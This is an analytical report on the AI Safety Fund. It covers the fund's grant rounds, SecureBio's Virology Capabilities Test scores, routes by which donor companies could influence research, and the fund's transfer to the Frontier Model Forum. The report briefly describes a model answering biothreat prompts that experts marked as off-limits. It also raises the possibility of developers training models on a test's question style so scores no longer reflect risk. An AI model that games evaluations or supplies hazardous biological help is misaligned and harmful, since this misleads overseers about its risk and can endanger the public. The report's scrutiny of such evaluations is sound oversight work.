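ICS usually stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, so the Nemesys project probably belongs under cybersecurity. FutureHouse builds AI systems for biological research, which explains its place in the table. The FAR.AI title is general enough to fit almost any call.

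Meridian had planned to fund eight to ten projects from the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls together. Even if SecureBio and FAR.AI both answered those calls, the total is eight, the bottom of that range. If both answered the agents call, it is six. The total may be low because the proposals were weaker than Meridian hoped, or because more of the money went to agent projects. The Forum may also have chosen the grantees instead of Meridian, since it was managing the fund when the awards were made, after Meridian closed.

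Unless the vaguely titled FAR.AI project is an exception, the synthetic-media topic in the agents call produced no grant.

Independent researchers were eligible too, but all 11 recipients are institutions. Four are universities, two are commercial firms (Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights), and the others are specialist research organisations. One would expect this, because one criterion rewards track records and the budget range is large enough to fund a team.

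At least two of the 11 had received money from the fund before. SecureBio got it for its virology test, and Nemesys Insights for a set of bacterial threat questions. The Frontier Model Forum reported the questions as finished in June 2025, months before the open round's awards, so the Nemesys money almost certainly came from the first round too.

The two groups may have won because Meridian had chosen well the first time and they had finished what they promised, in which case the open competition confirms the judgment behind the invitations. Or they may have had an advantage as incumbents, since they knew the administrator, had a finished product to point to, and were judged on criteria that explicitly rewarded previous projects. Both could be true. The scores would help to separate the two explanations, particularly the scores for impact and feasibility compared with those for qualifications.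 It would also help to know whether reviewers had read the groups' first-round results or had only seen that they'd held a grant.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known project the fund has helped pay for. It measures how well a model can help someone whose virology experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio wanted to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from colleagues and seldom write down. An exam on textbook facts would miss most of it.

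SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the team's method. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and those it recruited averaged almost six years. It found some through cold emails and many more through conversations at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. In all, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Finally, SecureBio removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

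That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. SecureBio excluded general laboratory methods, which are not very informative about virology, and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

The scoring is strict. In the multiple-choice format a question comes with several statements, any number of which may be correct. Under the exact-match rule in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one:

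Accuracy = (questions where the chosen set equals the correct set) ÷ (all questions)

There is no partial credit. With five statements there are 31 possible non-empty selections, so a score of 40% is far above the roughly 3% expected from blind guessing.

To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas where they considered themselves expert. The virologists had not written or reviewed those questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and they could use the internet, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise.

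SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already surpassed the median virologist, although SecureBio had expected to find models catching up with experts. A model had therefore passed that level before Meridian announced its first grants.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period.

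Scores have kept rising since. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public scoreboard, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. When SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 52.0% and became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54% by the summer.

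| Who took the test | Score | Share of experts beaten | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Not given | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | All | SecureBio |
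| GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | About 54% | All | SecureBio |

Models also improved on this scoreboard during the slow second round. OpenAI's o1, released a month before the first applications were due, is listed at 35%, and the best listed score had reached 48% by the month of the awards. Some applicants must have designed their projects around models that were well out of date by the time the money arrived.

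Each answer in the key is one that a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how well someone can predict their consensus. SecureBio's explanation for the models' results is that a model has absorbed scattered advice from the whole field, while any one virologist knows only part of it. This makes models look good relative to individuals, though a virologist who gets stuck in practice would ask colleagues. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of the models' remaining errors may therefore be the experts' mistakes, and a perfect score may be neither possible nor desirable.

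SecureBio says the VCT doesn't measure danger as such. It covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. Good advice also doesn't guarantee success in the lab, since a novice may ask the wrong question or botch the procedure. Testing whether the advice helps novices succeed requires an uplift study with real participants, such as the laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio.

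Still, the test was the only one of three biological risk benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* on which models' scores had not largely bunched up near the maximum, so it can still separate one model from another. It no longer works as a comparison with people, because a higher score has no human reference point once a model beats every expert.

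The companies also use the test. TakeoverBench quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes an excerpt from a framework in which one developer lists the test among its benchmarks. Anyone comparing developers' scores should check which version each used. Reflection AI tested its open-weight model on the text-only questions, against an expert score of 21.1%. It gave the full test as 279 questions, while SecureBio still counted 322 in April 2026.

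The VCT looks like a successful grant. It answered a question that both developers and regulators cared about, and other people took it up quickly. The fund's share of the credit is less clear, because the Forum wrote that it had "supported" the work without giving an amount, and SecureBio named no funder in its own post on the test. The VCT's success also doesn't prove that invitations work better than open calls. SecureBio later won a grant in the open competition, so an open call might well have found it the first time.

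### Other results

The Nemesys Insights project, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, contains about 1,000 prompts organised by the steps an attacker would have to take, so that a developer can see which steps a model helps with most. In June 2025 the Forum said the dataset and papers would follow after a review for hazardous information.

The first paper came out later that year, and other researchers have begun to use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls the framework an important step towards testing models against realistic threats, but criticises it for treating tasks one at a time and for having no explicit scale for how far a response escalates the danger.

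Meridian had promised in April 2024 that research outcomes would be publicly available. For these two projects, the public got at least some of the findings, but access to the questions was more limited. SecureBio's questions went to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. This is a reasonable reading of the promise and matches the later wording of the "accessibility" criterion.

A third piece of work is easy to credit to the fund by mistake. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a SecureBio test of AI agents on three molecular biology tasks. Every model beat the median human expert on each task it was willing to attempt. The test sounds just like the project for which SecureBio won its second-round grant. But the paper's acknowledgments list Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations", and AI companies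 were already reporting results from the test's tasks in May 2025, six months before the awards. The fund may have paid for later work on the test, or for something else.

Second-round projects could run for up to a year from awards made in November 2025, so most of their results would be due from late 2026.

### Records an assessor should ask for

Someone judging a fund like this from outside can see the calls, the winners and some of the results. The decisions in between are mostly invisible. For the AISF, these are the documents that would make them visible:

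- **The invitation list for the first round**, with who suggested each name, who declined and whom Meridian considered but left out.
- **The terms of reference for technical review**, in the final version, with the date on which Meridian adopted it.
- **Reviewers' names and employers.** One list for the whole round is enough. It shows whether the reviewers had the right expertise and how many worked for donors, without revealing who judged which proposal.
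- **Scores for every proposal**, criterion by criterion, with the weights and the number of proposals under each call. An assessor can then check whether a different weighting would have changed the winners.
- **Recusals**, meaning the cases in which a reviewer stood aside because of a tie to the applicant or a donor. A round with more than 100 proposals in such a small field ought to have produced several, so an empty register would be a bad sign.
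- **The reviewers' ranking next to the final awards**, with a reason for each difference. If the fund skipped the third-ranked proposal and paid for the fifteenth, there may be a good explanation, such as two proposals to do the same thing.
- **Reasons for rejection**, as sent to applicants. If several researchers with awkward subjects received the same vague sentence, that would be worth following up.

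Most of this information can stay private and still be useful. Rejected applicants don't want their scores made public, and reviewers write more frankly when the applicant won't learn their names. An auditor or a trustee can read the full file in confidence. The list of reviewers, the number of proposals and the weights could go on the website. The US National Institutes of Health, which handles far more applications, publishes the rosters of its review panels and sends applicants the reviewers' written critiques.

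## What the member companies could still influence

In all three of the AI Safety Fund's open calls, Meridian promised applicants that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of the funders would not rule a proposal out. By then the member companies had donated their money, and they had no formal power over Meridian Prime's board. They still had at least six possible ways to influence the fund: the advisory committee, the choice of topics, applicants' ties to the companies, the grant agreement, access to the models, and the decision whether to donate again.

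The promise about critical views rules out treating criticism as disqualifying, but a reviewer can still mark a critic down a little. It also covers opinions but not findings. If a researcher with no history of criticising anyone discovers halfway through a project that a donor's model does something alarming, what happens next depends on the grant agreement.

### How anyone could tell

Checking whether the winners include known critics of the companies doesn't reveal much. Suppose 5 of the roughly 100 applicants in the open round were critics, and each had the same 11% chance as everyone else. The chance that none of them won would be 0.89 to the fifth power, or about 56%, so a fair process would leave all five out more often than not. Finding one critic among the winners wouldn't settle the matter either, since a fund that wanted to look independent would make sure to include one.

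Individual decisions are better evidence of whether the fund kept its promise. The promise would be broken if a company employee's dislike of a critic kept a good proposal from being funded, or if a grantee delayed or softened a result because a donor asked. It is harder to show that the promise was kept. The best evidence would be another grant to a team that had published, on time, a result that embarrassed a donor.

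SecureBio's work comes closest to testing the promise. Models outscored most virologists on its virology test, and SecureBio later won a second grant. That is some evidence that the promise holds, but companies can tolerate a result that makes a model look both dangerous and very capable. A finding that a company's safeguards don't work, or that it broke its own rules on releasing models, would be a much harder test. Neither of the two finished projects that the Forum has described produced such a finding.

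Meridian made the promise, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of company representatives, made the second-round awards after taking over the fund. In April 2024, Meridian's update on the Forum's website described the fund as "administered independently by the Meridian Institute". The Forum's current fund page uses "independent" only to describe the research. The new wording is accurate, but people who applied in January 2025 had relied on the old promise.

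### The advisory committee

In the launch statement on the Frontier Model Forum's website, the companies wrote that Meridian's work would be supported by an advisory committee of "independent external experts, experts from AI companies, and individuals with experience in grantmaking". They did not say how many members each group would have, whether the company experts would come from the donors, or whether the committee would vote on grants.

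It isn't clear that the committee ever existed. Meridian's April 2024 update mentions it only in connection with sharing results, and no later mention has turned up. Neither the calls nor the Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the second-round winners refers to it. The Forum's annual report names all six members of its own board but nobody who advised the fund.

The companies announced a committee with seats for company experts, but no public document names a member or records a meeting, so it is unknown whether company employees joined. Meridian may have set up the committee without publicising it, or it may have dropped the idea and hired reviewers for each call.

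A seat would have mattered even without a vote, because so few proposals could win. Suppose three reviewers give a strong proposal 5, 5 and 4 out of five, an average of 4.67. If one of the reviewers who gave it a 5 worked for a donor and gave it a 3 instead, the average would fall to 4.0. When only 11 of 100 proposals win, the proposal could easily lose the grant because of that drop, without anyone having objected to it. The low score could also be sincere, since an engineer who believes that the company's safeguards work will see less point in a project that tries to break them.

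An adviser who reads a hundred proposals also learns which weaknesses outside researchers plan to look for in their employer's models, perhaps a year before any results come out. The company might use this information to fix the weaknesses early, which would be good. But it might also train its model on the kind of question a proposed test would ask, and the test would then measure that training instead of the underlying risk.

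### The choice of topics

The topics overlapped with the Forum's workstreams, but it is unknown whether company staff helped choose them. The promise to critics does not protect them if a call for proposals leaves out their subject.

Research on other industries offers some evidence of how sponsors use this kind of influence. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors, seven analysed companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers. The comparisons showed that industry sponsors tend to favour questions about products and activities they can sell. The internal documents showed companies promoting topics that supported their legal and policy positions. Because the review does not combine the studies into one estimate,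 it offers evidence of the direction of sponsors' influence but not its size.

A historical case is closer to the AISF. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses internal sugar industry documents from 1959 to 1971. The institute, a US government body, was planning a research programme against tooth decay. The industry built relationships with the institute's leaders and submitted a report on research priorities. The institute put 78% of that report into its call for research applications, and the priorities left out research that could have harmed the industry, such as work on eating less sugar.

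The institute was a separate body with its own legal authority and money, yet it issued a call made largely of the industry's text. Having an outside administrator therefore doesn't rule out this kind of influence. To calculate a figure like the 78% for the AISF, an investigator would need any text the companies sent to Meridian and the drafts of the calls.

Pooling donations helps guard against the interests of a single donor. If Google wanted a topic because it would embarrass OpenAI, the other donors would have reason to object. Pooling does much less against interests that all the companies share, such as preferring tests of models to studies of how companies behave. The sugar industry also pursued its shared interests through a joint body. The philanthropic donors could balance these shared interests, but nobody has published evidence that they took part in choosing topics.

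To its credit, the AISF asked researchers in its calls to measure how much AI models could help with biological weapons and hacking, which are among the worst harms anyone attributes to the donors' products, whereas the sugar industry wanted less research on the harm its product caused. Companies can still gain from research on misuse, since it puts part of the blame on the user. But that is very different from steering scientists towards a vaccine against tooth decay so that they would stop asking about sugar.

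The Frontier Model Forum now controls this route directly, because it decides which "urgent bottlenecks" the remaining money goes to. Fewer teams can do the work when the scope is narrow, so choosing the bottleneck will often mean choosing who gets the grant.

### Applicants with ties to the companies

Applicants had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian linked to the policy from each call, and the file was on the fund's website by November 2024. That website is no longer reachable, and the Forum's page on the fund doesn't include a copy, so outsiders can no longer check whom the policy barred.

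The calls show that the policy existed before the deadline and covered applicants, but not whether it also covered reviewers, Meridian's staff or members of the advisory committee, for whom it would have mattered more. The grant-listing site fundsforNGOs copied part of the fund's eligibility text, but the only restriction in that copy is on countries under comprehensive US sanctions.

A conflict-of-interest policy is hard to write for such a small field. If it bars only the donors' employees, it does not cover consultants, shareholders, doctoral students on company fellowships or laboratories that use free computing credits, but barring all of them would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

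Nemesys Insights is an example of the difficulty. While the firm's proposal in the open round was pending, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) named it as an outside evaluator of Amazon's model. The Forum gave Nemesys a grant four months after the paper came out. Amazon is not one of the fund's donors, but it has a seat on the Forum's board.

Nemesys reported a result that was unwelcome to its client, Amazon, and Amazon's paper included it. Nemesys put 120 prompts to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer blind, which presumably means without knowing the others' scores or which model had written it. The model directly answered 78 of the prompts, including 44 that experts had marked as questions it definitely should not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability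 that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats. However, Amazon had defined the threshold that the finding fell short of.

None of this shows that the tie helped Nemesys win its grant, and Nemesys had also completed a first-round project for the fund. Routine information is missing about whether Nemesys declared the Amazon work, whether the policy required it to, and whether anyone with a link to Amazon stood aside from the decision.

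### The grant agreement

Before applying, researchers had to read a template of the grant agreement and confirm that they could sign it. The template was on the same website as the conflict-of-interest policy, and neither is still online. Its file name marked it as the final version for round two, which suggests that the first round had a different one. There is no public record of either version's terms on publication, prior review or ownership of results.

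These are the terms that decide whether a grantee is independent in practice:

- **Publication.** A good agreement gives researchers the right to publish whatever they find. A bad one requires the funder's consent.
- **Prior review.** A funder might get 30 days to read a paper and comment, after which the researchers can publish anyway. If there is no deadline, the right to comment can work as a veto.
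- **Ownership.** Researchers usually keep their data and code and give the funder a licence. If the funder owns them, it can stop anyone from reusing a test.
- **Termination.** A funder that can end a grant at any time, for any reason, doesn't need a veto over publication.

Medical research has settled norms for some of these terms. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed research administrators at 107 US medical schools. More than 85% would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. They disagreed on subtler terms. For example, half would let the sponsor write the first draft. An assessor who obtains the AISF agreement could start by asking whether those schools would accept it.

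Requiring applicants to accept the template in advance gives every grantee the same terms and saves months of argument with university lawyers. But a university that objects to a clause has little chance of removing it.

The available public record points mostly towards openness, since the calls' accessibility criterion favoured open-source release. But at least one project, the Nemesys dataset on bacterial threats, had to wait while it was reviewed for hazardous information. The Frontier Model Forum did not say who was reviewing it or how long that could take, and its annual report six months later still listed the review as pending.

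The Forum has been more specific about its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, which it funds separately from the AISF. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results before publication, and that review will determine whether and when they come out. The design is sensible in that the companies don't make the decision themselves, but the Forum gave no deadline and did not say who appoints the board.

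Some review before publication is reasonable for research on biological weapons, but a result that is dangerous to publish can also embarrass a donor. If a paper shows how to get a donor's model to explain a hazardous procedure, an honest reviewer might hold it back for safety, and the donor would be glad to avoid the embarrassment. Outside reviewers would solve most of this problem if they had a fixed deadline and could remove hazardous details but not conclusions.

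The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its standard contract for Alignment Project grants, but DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* states that the project's other funders may use different terms. A researcher funded through the project could therefore end up with a company's contract. The AISF pooled its donors' money and used one contract template for everyone in a round, so no single company could attach its own conditions to a particular grant. This is an advantage of pooling, though one bad clause would affect every grantee.

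### Access to the models

A company can affect research on its models without any contact with the fund. Because the AI Safety Fund's calls offered no special access, researchers would mostly have used the same paid accounts as other customers. The company writes the terms for those accounts, can suspend them, and may be able to read the prompts. It can also change its filters or retire the model during a one-year project.

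A model's filters limit what outside testers can learn about it. In the Amazon evaluation, the model refused or partly deflected 42 of the 120 prompts. On those prompts, the testers learned that the safeguard worked but little about what the model knew, which anyone who later gets past the safeguard will find out. Outside testers with ordinary accounts have to guess what a model knows unless the developer gives them a version with fewer filters.

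A member company may have given some AISF grantees free credits, fewer restrictions or early access and given others nothing, but there is no public evidence of this. Companies do give some outside groups early access. SecureBio tested OpenAI's models before their release in 2026, but nothing links that testing to its AISF grants.

The companies' strongest influence may come from grantees' need for their cooperation. A grant of about $470,000 lasts a year, but a group that tests frontier models for a living will need that cooperation for as long as it exists. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers whatever the grant agreement says, and an outside administrator can't do much about that.

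### Whether to give again

The donors could not take back their gifts, but they could decline to give more. The list of donors has not grown since the launch, and nobody has said whether Meridian and the companies discussed a second gift, whether Meridian asked for one, or whether the companies refused.

The threat that member companies won't renew their funding affects the administrator first. Meridian Prime had very little money it could spend freely, so it had a strong reason to want another gift. Such an administrator might avoid an awkward grant without being asked. There is no evidence that Meridian did so, but this kind of caution would probably leave none.

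A decision not to renew is also hard to interpret, because companies can lose interest, cut budgets or prefer another fund, as OpenAI may have done when it gave a larger sum to the Alignment Project. It would be suspicious if several donors withdrew soon after a damaging paper, but not if a fund simply ran down, as in this case.

### The case for having companies involved

The notice about the fund's move, which survives in an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's website, promotes the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research funding to emerging safety priorities. This is a sales pitch, but there is a good argument behind it, because the companies know things that outsiders don't.

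Some of what the companies know never becomes public. In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share information on threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses in their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the Forum has also proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. A fund that never talks to company staff will choose its topics without the private results, and perhaps without those shared only with trusted experts.

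The most practical benefit of company input is that staff could warn a fund when a proposed benchmark will be too easy by the time it's finished. A benchmark can take a year to build, and models may improve a lot in that time. Only company staff could give this warning, because they know how unreleased models score on existing tests.

To share inside knowledge in a pooled fund, an adviser from one company would have to discuss its unreleased models in front of a competitor, or at least with an administrator who also talks to its competitors. Most employers would not allow it. The argument from inside knowledge is therefore stronger for a company that runs its own grant programme than for a fund with four rival donors, unless the information comes through an arrangement like the Forum's.

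The argument also supports a narrower role than the one the companies gave themselves. It justifies asking a biosecurity engineer at Anthropic which kinds of test have become too easy, but not letting that engineer score proposals. It gives even less support for a role for the Forum's board, most of whose members work in policy or public affairs. Companies are useful before a call for proposals, when the fund needs to know what is worth testing, and after a project, when somebody has to run the finished test on real models. The case for involving them is weakest in between, when the fund is choosing grantees.

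### Closing the routes

Each route needs its own safeguard, and each safeguard can fail in a way that an assessor could notice.

| Route | Safeguard | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Company staff answer written technical questions but don't score proposals, and the fund publishes members' names and employers | The fund won't say who is on the committee, or company members attend the meeting that ranks proposals |
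| Topics | The fund publishes companies' suggestions next to the final call and keeps some money for subjects outside it | Whole passages of the call match a donor's text, or no money ever goes to an outside subject |
| Applicants' ties | A public policy covers applicants, reviewers and staff, and the fund lists declared ties with each award | Nobody ever declares a tie or stands aside |
| Grant agreement | The template stays public, grantees can publish any result, and outside experts have a fixed time to check for hazards | Papers stay in review after the deadline, or published versions no longer name the model tested |
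| Access to models | Donor companies promise all grantees the same access and agree not to suspend accounts for approved tests | Access depends on personal contacts, or accounts close after bad results |
| Renewal | Donors commit several years' money at the start, and no group of companies provides most of it | Talks about the next gift wait for a particular paper to come out |

Publishing the policy, the template and the committee's membership is easy, provided someone keeps the files online after the administrator closes. The renewal safeguard is harder, because donors would have to commit for years to an organisation they haven't yet seen at work. A shorter commitment with a fixed decision date, set before any results are due, would be a reasonable compromise.

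Only the companies can provide equal access to their models. An administrator has to get them to promise this in the gift agreement before it accepts their money, because until then they still want something from the administrator.

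## Transferring the fund when the administrator closed

Meridian ran out of money before it could announce the second round of grants, whose three calls had closed in January 2025. On 12 May, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded the grants in November and named the 11 recipients on 11 December, more than ten months after the last deadline.

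### Why Meridian closed

The Meridian Institute had worked for 28 years on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. It blamed its closure on a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding environment for US nonprofits. Kevin Cavanaugh, who chaired the boards of the Institute and Meridian Prime, said that recent policy shifts had come on top of an "already-challenging financial picture". In its final tax return, available on Siviq, Meridian Prime also cited a loss of federal funding.

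None of this had to do with the AISF, whose millions were restricted and so could not help Meridian itself. The Meridian Institute called unrestricted funding "an important lifeline" for struggling organisations. Meridian Prime held $121,114 in unrestricted funds at the start of its last financial year, enough for about 23 days of spending at the previous year's rate.

The Institute planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September, with its general counsel, Laurie Ristino, in charge. It promised to find a new sponsor for every organisation whose money it held as a fiscal sponsor, but did not mention the AISF in its notice. The Frontier Model Forum dates the closure announcement to June 2025, a month after it was made, perhaps because the fund's money was transferred in June.

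### Where the money went

A US charity that closes must list on its final tax return the assets it distributed, when, and to whom. Meridian Prime listed five cash payments.

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Type of organisation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Frontier Model Forum | Business league | $7,000,000 |
| 26 June | EarthShare | Charity | $141,371 |
| 1 August | EarthShare | Charity | $61,442 |
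| 12 August | Frontier Model Forum | Business league | $554,260 |
| 12 August | Meridian Institute | Charity | $413,674 |
| Total | | | $8,170,747 |

The Forum received $7,554,260 in all, most of it 30 days after Meridian announced its closure. That was quick for a group that was laying off most of its staff, and it meant most of the money was transferred before any dispute with creditors could delay it.

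In the rest of the return, Meridian Prime entered zero for income, grants and expenses in its closing year, and removed its entire opening balance of $11,206,337 on one line as an "other" change in net assets. A charity can't operate for months and then close without spending anything, so the zeros are probably placeholders for figures that nobody could retrieve once Meridian Prime had lost access to its financial system. Meridian Prime also reported that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements.

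Meridian Prime began the year with $13,230,058 in assets, made up of $10,724,001 in cash and $2,506,057 that others owed it. It owed $2,023,721. If it paid those debts in full, as it reported, and made the five payments, about $3.0 million was left with no listed recipient.

The gap could have an ordinary explanation. If Meridian Prime never collected the $2.5 million it was owed, only about $530,000 is unexplained, and the costs of operating and closing could account for that. It may also have paid first-round grants during the year. The gap is evidence of poor records, but not of theft. Meridian Prime reported on its standard return that it had not discovered a significant diversion of its assets during the year.

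An auditor would still ask about the $413,674 that went to the Meridian Institute. That is more than three times the unrestricted money Meridian Prime had at the start of the year. The payment may have covered staff time on restricted projects, which would be legitimate, but the return lists no purpose for any of the five payments.

The Forum's figures allow a rough check on the AISF's share. If the fund had $12 million and the first round took $4 million, $8 million should have remained. The Forum received about $450,000 less, a difference of under 4% of the fund, which is a plausible cost for 20 months of administration. But these are round numbers, and the check assumes that everything the Forum received was AISF money.

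### The new holder

Most of the fund's money therefore went to a business league whose board consists of company representatives. The donors had avoided this in 2023 by paying a charity. A charity that closes must pass on its assets for charitable purposes, so the Forum should be holding this money under a written restriction. Neither the Forum nor Meridian has published one.

The Forum had little experience handling such sums. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, also on Siviq, shows total assets of about $1 million and no grants paid. The Forum hired its first employee besides the executive director in March 2024. Each of its voting members could appoint one director. It had a conflict-of-interest policy for its board but reported no written policy on keeping documents, though it may have adopted one since.

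The Frontier Model Forum's financial year ends in June, so the $7 million arrived in the year to June 2025. The Forum reported operating revenue of only $3 million for that year, so it must have counted the transfer separately. Its tax return for the year to June 2026 should list each US organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount. That would give the sizes of most second-round grants, which the Forum has not published.

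### Who chose the 11 grantees

The Frontier Model Forum reported that it "awarded" the second round in November 2025. Neither the Forum nor Meridian has named the people who ranked the more than 100 proposals and made the final selection, or said when they finished.

The dates fit at least three accounts. Meridian's reviewers may have finished a ranking before 12 May and left the Forum to sign the agreements. They had enough time, since ten reviewers splitting 600 hours of reading would each have needed less than two weeks. Meridian may instead have handed over proposals that nobody had finished scoring, and the Forum may have run the review itself between June and November. Or the Forum may have received a ranking and changed it.

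The evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these. According to the transition notice on the AI Safety Fund website, the Forum would share "funding outcomes from the recent grant cycle", which could mean decisions already made or still to come. The Forum took about five months after the first payment to make the awards, which suggests it did more than sign off on them. But even with a finished ranking, it would have had to replace Meridian Prime's agreements with new ones and check budgets that were six months old.

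If Meridian's reviewers produced the ranking and the Forum followed it, outside reviewers chose the second round's grantees and the Forum, the companies' industry body, paid out the grants. If the Forum produced the ranking, it chose the grantees itself, even though the fund's calls had promised independence from its funders. The Forum could settle this by publishing when the ranking was made, who made it and which awards, if any, departed from it.

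The Forum presumably received the proposals too, since it needed them to draw up the grants. Some applicants had agreed to let Meridian share their applications with other philanthropists, but an industry body is a more sensitive recipient because its members make the models the researchers planned to test. It is unknown whether anyone asked the applicants again, or whether Forum staff showed proposals to member companies.

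### The reason given for choosing the Forum

The AI Safety Fund notice recommended the Forum mainly for its closeness to AI developers. Further down, the same page still described the fund as "independently administered by Meridian".

The companies never explained why they wanted an outside administrator, though the Frontier Model Forum wrote in the launch announcement that the discussion of AI safety would benefit from "a wider range of voices and perspectives". The obvious reason for using one is that people with a stake in the results shouldn't control the money. The arrangement was meant to keep the fund at a distance from the developers, so it is odd to recommend a successor for being close to them.

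The timing further weakens the argument. By June 2025 the fund had written its calls and was choosing among applicants, or had just chosen them, and closeness to the companies helps least at that stage.

The notice left out a better argument for the transfer. The Forum, founded by the four donor companies, already knew the fund and could take $7 million within a month, while a new charity would have needed time to examine the fund's obligations and agree terms. Meridian did find a charity, EarthShare, to receive some of its other money, but those sums were far smaller. Nobody has said whether Meridian approached another charity about the AISF, or whether the four philanthropic donors agreed to the transfer.

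The parties could also have closed the AISF and let the Forum start a fund under a new name. EA Funds, a charitable grantmaking programme, did this with its Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety work among other things. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that EA Funds chose not to hand the old name to a new team, mainly because of what the old fund's track record reflected. The AISF kept its name, mission and pending applications while the people in charge changed, so applicants could easily have assumed that the old promises still held.

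### The delay

None of the three calls gave a date for decisions. Other funders do set targets, though they often miss them. Open Philanthropy closed a biosecurity call on 11 May 2026 and aimed to answer everyone by the end of June. That call asked only for expressions of interest, which take less time to read than full proposals. Astralis Foundation expects to make final decisions within eight weeks on *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its call for about $10 million of work on the role of countries other than the US and China.

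Meridian's closure explains much of the AISF's longer delay, but Meridian had already taken 16 weeks without announcing a result. That is not unreasonable for more than 100 full proposals in several technical fields. Still, the closure would not have affected the round if a faster review had produced decisions by the end of April.

A delay like this hurts applicants whether or not they win. A small research group can run out of money while it waits, and a university can't hold a post open indefinitely for someone whose salary depends on the grant. A date, even a late one, would let them decide when to give up and apply elsewhere. The transition notice named who would announce the results but gave no date. On 13 June, two days after the first payment, the Frontier Model Forum published a post on its grant-making. It included a contact address for the fund but didn't mention Meridian's closure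 or the pending round.

### What is left

The Forum received $7,554,260 and awarded more than $5.2 million in the second round, so at most about $2.35 million remains. That would pay for about five more grants of the second round's average size. Less may remain if the Forum took on unpaid first-round instalments or charged its own costs to the fund.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks, but it has not said what the bottlenecks are or how it will choose the projects. The wording suggests solicited grants. Before the transfer, the Forum had a web page inviting researchers interested in future rounds to fill in a form, but the current version of the page has no such invitation.

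No grant or call for proposals from 2026 has been found. The Frontier Model Forum's news list includes an information-sharing update in February and congressional testimony in June, but nothing about the fund after December 2025. The Forum may have made small grants without announcing them, in which case they should appear in its tax returns.

With about $2 million left, another open competition on the same scale would waste a lot of applicants' time, so a narrow invitation-only round is reasonable. But as in the first round, outsiders won't know how researchers get onto the list, and this time the companies' own industry body controls it.

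### What to settle before the first gift

The donors could have settled most of this in the gift agreement in 2023, when nobody was under pressure.

The agreement should name an organisation that will take over if the administrator closes, and that organisation should sign it too. The successor should be a charity with money of its own and no close ties to the donors. If donors leave the choice open, they'll have to choose in a crisis, when the only organisation ready to act may be their own. The administrator should also have to warn the donors when its unrestricted money falls below, say, six months of running costs. Meridian Prime was already below that level on its first substantial balance sheet.

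Meridian Prime was a separate legal entity from the Meridian Institute, which may have helped protect the $7 million. But it had no employees of its own, and its bookkeeping collapsed along with the rest of the group. A fund needs its own bank account and a ledger that keeps its money apart from the administrator's other projects, with copies of the ledger sent regularly to an outside accountant. With these in place, an assessor could have traced the unexplained $3.0 million in an afternoon.

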